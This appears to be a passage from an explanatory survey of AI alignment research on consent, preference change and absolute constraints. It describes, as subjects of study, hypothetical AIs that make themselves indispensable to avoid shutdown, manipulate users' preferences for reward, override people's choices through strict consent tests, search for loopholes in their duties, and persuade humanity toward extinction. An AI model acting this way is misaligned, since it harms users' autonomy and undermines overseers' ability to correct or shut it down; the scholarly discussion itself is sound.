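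A ban on misleading requests works only if someone recognises them. A rule that lets a regulator write the wording, or the user choose the time, takes those choices away from the AI, so no one has to list the ways it might abuse them. A "never" rule goes further by reducing Y to zero. These rules leave the AI fewer options to search, but it may still influence the regulator, or the user's circumstances before she chooses.

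Carey and Everitt try to set out what a complete solution would require, using the case of an AI that a person can shut down. The AI must stop when the person tells it to. It must ensure that she would tell it to stop whenever stopping is better for her, given what she knows. And stopping it must not leave her worse off than a neutral starting point, which prevents the AI from staying on by making itself indispensable. They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions does her no harm on average.

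Applied directly, these conditions require the AI to know what is truly good for the person. If designers could specify that, they could have the AI pursue it, and asking her would be much less useful. The conditions also don't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. She might still be right not to shut it down.

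## Changed preferences, overruled choices and acts no consent permits

Rules about how an AI may ask for consent apply only once it asks, and by then it may have spent months changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

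Alice may simply have changed her mind. But if the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly without guilt and be truly satisfied, although the Alice who gave the first instruction would have been horrified.

Her consent to the order would pass most of the tests used in medicine. She is competent, she knows what fast food does to people, and nobody is pressuring her. If someone else asked her in private, she would say yes again.

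### A model of changing preferences

AI researchers usually represent a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, which scores whatever the AI might do. Carroll and colleagues let this function change with the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the reward function she would use in state θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of behaving scores best under the R_θ of every state the person could reach.

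In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores this at −100 in his natural state, but at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. Its total is positive from the third step, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states, where the change can't be reversed. If the average score after the change is higher than the best the AI could get without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

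Such an AI may do something that the person rejects both before and after being influenced. Suppose a woman scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence makes her more enthusiastic about everything, so she then scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both cases, but the AI gets 20 per step by continuing to influence her and only 5 by leaving her alone.

Making the AI plan less far ahead would save Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. For example, a short-sighted system favours clickbait, because clickbait gets attention immediately and loses the reader's trust only later.

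### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose scores an AI should try to maximise.

| Notion | Scores that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's scores at each moment | Rewards the AI for converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's scores at the end, applied to everything that happened | Ignores every earlier objection |
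| Initial reward | The person's scores at the start | Locks in early wishes, and can still push people into lives they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The scores the person would have given without the AI | Can't improve on how the person would have developed anyway, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Scores at each moment, as long as the AI leaves the person's development unchanged | Leaves the AI little it can do |
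| Myopic reward | The person's present score for the next step only | Favours clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | The scores of one state that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which state that is |
| ParetoUD | The scores of every state, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the second problem with initial reward. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves his initial wishes encourages him to become one, and he hates the life. The AI keeps encouraging him because his present misery doesn't count. Natural shifts reward, which resembles Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives, gives the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had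 left him alone.

The two most cautious notions avoid these outcomes mainly by having the AI do nothing. Under constrained real-time reward, the AI does nothing or follows the ordinary default in all five worked examples, and under ParetoUD it does so in four. In the fifth, a man called Charlie drinks less water than he wants to. ParetoUD allows the AI to make him anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more, a result that Carroll and colleagues find hard to assess.

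The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows every state a person could reach and how she would score things in it, which is much more than real designers would know.

A consent rule involves a similar choice about whose scores count. If the rule requires only that Alice agree today, her earlier instruction doesn't count, and an assistant that has changed her wishes can act on the new ones.

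### Which self should decide?

The earlier Alice has a strong claim, because she foresaw the temptation and gave her instruction to deal with it. But always obeying the earlier self would stop people from growing. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

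People who change their minds may know more than they did before. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in people's moral judgments while they give feedback to an AI from changes the AI might ignore. The AI should follow people's later decisions if these reflect better-formed preferences, but the case for doing so is weaker if people have stopped weighing all the information in front of them. By this standard, good test results from a doctor would be a legitimate reason for Alice to relax her diet, but soothing messages that the assistant sends because they raise its score would not be.

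A third candidate is the Alice who would have existed without the AI's influence. Nobody can ask this Alice what she wants, and once the real Alice has spent five years with an assistant, it would be hard to guess. Some philosophers go further and appeal to an ideal self who is calm and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a person in such a state, or reliably tell from her behaviour which choices come from bias.

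Rough approximations may still help. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a study in which researchers trained article recommenders on either the preferences people said they had or the ones they said they would like to have. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got less engagement, but people felt they had spent their time better.

No formula that uses only the scores can choose the right self in every case. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is too tired to exercise and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and approves of the nudging. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would object to converting Bob but not to nudging Diana.

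Part of the difference may lie in how the change happens. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. It cites the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to covert influence because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. An assistant could therefore ask Alice in advance whether it may try to change how she feels about food. Diana might well agree to nudges on a day when she has energy. Asking in advance extends the consent requirement to the influence itself, although nobody could list beforehand every way a daily companion might affect a person.

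### Adaptive preferences

People's wishes can also shrink to fit what they can get. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's wish has changed without his noticing, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. He hasn't learned anything about the grapes, and he didn't set out to want less, as a Stoic might.

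Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to injustice in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes malnourished women in rural India who lacked reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction is poor evidence of how well society treats them. She proposed looking instead at their capabilities, what they are able to do and be.

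The shop owner who gave a software company her customers' records could develop an adaptive preference. She agreed reluctantly at first, because her bookkeeper had gone out of business. Ten years later she may no longer see why anyone would want to keep such records private. She would then agree willingly, even if the company had never tried to persuade her.

Adapting preferences to new circumstances is often sensible. Someone who loses a leg and swaps mountaineering for chess hasn't deceived himself, and it would be insulting to tell him that his love of chess doesn't count. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends such preferences when the person endorses them on reflection. This defence is weaker when an AI can influence the reflection too.

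*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adapts the capability approach to AI. Its criteria are whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. An inspector could check some of these, for example by trying to move the shop owner's accounts to another bookkeeper, without deciding which of her wishes are genuine.

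### Limiting how far an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to set limits on it. They divide preferences into layers, from passing urges through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. They then propose five constraints:

- The AI may cause only limited conflict between the layers, such as between Alice's appetite and her concern for her health.
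- The person must be able to look back on what happened without too much regret.
- The AI may move her preferences only a limited distance from where they would have been under some baseline.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Alice's case could pass the second test, because Kanwal and Tran judge regret by the preferences she has at the end. The third test suits her case better because it caps both the gap from the baseline at any one time and the sum of the gaps over time. If the assistant raised her liking for fast food by 2 points and it stayed there for 50 weeks, the sum would reach 100. Even a small change therefore adds up to a large total if it lasts, but so does a lasting love of poetry that came from a good AI teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human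 tutor's influence could serve as the baseline in education.

They acknowledge a harder problem with the baseline. If someone is addicted to gambling, keeping her close to the life she would have had without the AI preserves the addiction. Their proposal is less cautious than ParetoUD because it tolerates some influence, but someone has to decide how much. They sketch the proposal mathematically but don't test it.

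### When an AI rejects a yes

An AI that rejected all consent that seemed poorly informed, pressured or shaped by outside influence would overrule people very often. If valid consent required understanding four facts, and each person had an independent 75% chance of understanding each one, only about 32% of people would qualify. People who are ill, rushed or poorly educated would probably fail most often, and they may have the most to gain from the AI's help.

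John Stuart Mill offers a more restrained approach in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. An AI that doubts someone's consent could likewise explain what she seems to have missed, suggest a version of the action that she can undo, or let her confirm the next day.

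Strict tests of consent are easier to justify when the AI proposed the action than when the person did. If the AI made the proposal, it may have produced the person's yes, and rejecting that yes means she loses an offer. If it refuses to send money she has asked it to send, it blocks her own plan.

Defenders of strict tests can reply that the tests needn't apply to every choice. Feinberg argued that a choice should have to be more fully voluntary as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to reverse. Suppose that out of 100 yeses, 80 are valid and 20 are not. A mild test blocks 10 invalid yeses and 4 valid ones, while a strict test blocks 19 invalid and 32 valid. The strict test stops 9 more invalid yeses but overrules 28 more people who gave valid consent. The stricter test is worthwhile only if acting on an invalid yes does more than about three times as much harm as overruling a valid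 one. Deleting someone's only copy of her family photographs might meet that condition, but booking her the wrong restaurant would not.

This reply is weak because somebody has to judge how grave an act is. A woman who wants to give most of her savings to her church may consider it the best thing she will ever do, while an AI classifies it as a catastrophe. It would be safer to measure gravity by how hard the act is to undo than by how wise it seems, and to let her appeal to a human. A delay of a few days might be reasonable for a gift that large, but a permanent veto would give the AI control over how she lives.

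### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill strongly opposed interfering with people for their own good, but he thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. He wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". People normally leave a man's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all future use of it.

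Mill also regarded a voluntary choice as evidence that the chosen life is desirable, or at least bearable, to the person who chose it. A servant who is free to leave gives new evidence of this every day he stays, but a man who has sold himself into slavery gives none after the sale, because he would have to stay even if he hated it.

Both arguments count against letting people give an AI permanent control over their lives. Even if everyone's consent were valid at the time, they would lose the power to show that they had come to regret it. Alice may ask her assistant to refuse her fast food, but for the same reason she should have some way to cancel the instruction, perhaps after a delay.

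People validly agree to many irreversible things, such as amputations, but an amputation leaves the patient free to make her other decisions, while permanent control by an AI would affect all of them. The case against such control is even stronger when a whole society agrees to it, because its children would have to live under a decision they never made.

A right to withdraw that people couldn't use in practice wouldn't satisfy Mill's second argument. If a city could no longer run its hospitals or its water supply without an AI, its failure to switch the AI off would be little evidence that people still wanted it.

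### Why moral rules need not make an AI safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that designers would be wrong to hope that an AI with good moral principles would recognise such limits for itself. He extends this argument to deontological principles, which forbid certain kinds of act and don't judge acts by their results alone. One of his examples starts from a consent requirement.

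Many moral theories hold that it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without her consent. Every life includes serious harms, and nobody can consent to being born, so some philosophers conclude that having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this argument might be forbidden to harm anyone, but it could try to persuade humanity to stop reproducing. It might need to convince only a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce the rest. D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious objection to voluntary extinction within contractualism, the theory that bases morality on principles nobody could reasonably reject.

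D'Alessandro thinks extinction after such a campaign would still be a tragedy, as a suicide chosen under severe pressure can be. The AI might not need to deceive anyone, and he doubts there is a clear line between manipulation and very skilful honest persuasion. A rule against manipulation might therefore not stop the campaign.

The AI might also dismiss people's objections. If it is certain of its principles and believes they make reproduction wrong, it can treat anyone who disagrees as unreasonable. An AI that tests whether both agreement and refusal are rational could overrule people's refusals in the same way.

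D'Alessandro would put safety before morality when the two conflict and the risk is catastrophic. He reasons that people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction, and that nobody could be sure an AI had the right principles and was applying them correctly. He doesn't claim that every moral rule is dangerous. His examples depend on an AI that follows an argument to a conclusion most people would take as a reason to reject the argument.

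### Absolute constraints

An alternative is to forbid certain acts, whatever they might achieve and whoever agrees to them. Barrington (2023) supports such bans in *Absolutist AI* by arguing that if an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people, it is far more likely that something has gone wrong with the AI than that the killing is justified.

The same argument applies to consent. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting everyone's valid consent to its permanent rule and a 1 in 20 chance of getting their agreement by manipulation. If everyone then agrees, the odds are 50 to 1 that the AI manipulated them, so a ban that ignores their agreement would be correct in about 98% of such cases. These probabilities are invented, but agreement is weak evidence of valid consent whenever the AI is much more likely to get that agreement by manipulation.

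Absolute bans are hard to apply to acts that only risk harm. If an AI may not take any chance of killing someone, it can't drive a car. If the ban covers only certain death, the AI is allowed to take terrible risks. Barrington proposes that the AI first calculate the expected weight of the duties each act might violate, then round the result, and consider benefits only to break ties. Suppose a killing has a weight of 100 and the AI rounds to the nearest 10. A 4% risk has an expected weight of 4, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 6% risk rounds to 10, and no benefit can justify it if a safe option exists. Killing 1,000 people would weigh 100,000, so the AI would have to avoid even a 0.1% risk of that.

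This partly answers two of D'Alessandro's objections to absolute bans. The first is that a simple probability threshold gives an AI no reason to prefer the less terrible of two forbidden acts, but Barrington's weights provide one. The second is that any threshold would be arbitrary. The choice of rounding, which Barrington leaves to depend on context, is still arbitrary.

The rule has an odd result in Barrington's example of Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. The 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. Yet he should refuse to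 pull it if he knows that the first chamber is loaded, and also if he knows that it isn't.

Barrington argues that this is reasonable for someone who takes duties seriously, but it suggests a loophole in a consent rule. An AI that was 99% sure someone agreed might be allowed to act without asking her. If it asked, she might refuse, and it would have to obey. The AI could therefore do better by its own standards if it didn't ask, so designers would need to add a duty to find out whether she agrees.

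Small risks also add up. If each of 100 requests for a little more control has an independent 1% chance of making that control permanent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the AI has taken some risk. The AI would then have to keep a record of every small permission it has gained.

Such a system could have one part that searches for the most valuable plan and another that vetoes any that are too risky. The first part would learn to propose plans that the second lets through. Barrington hopes it will stop valuing forbidden acts, but he accepts that an AI will still have reason to look for loopholes in its duties.

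Absolute duties avoid the difficult balancing that indifference requires. Barrington's AI may prefer to stay switched on, as long as it has a duty to let people switch it off. Similarly, an AI could prefer a yes and still have an absolute duty to accept a no, so nobody would have to calculate the right reward for a refusal. The duty would have to forbid interfering with the answer as well as disobeying it, and the designers would have to define interference.
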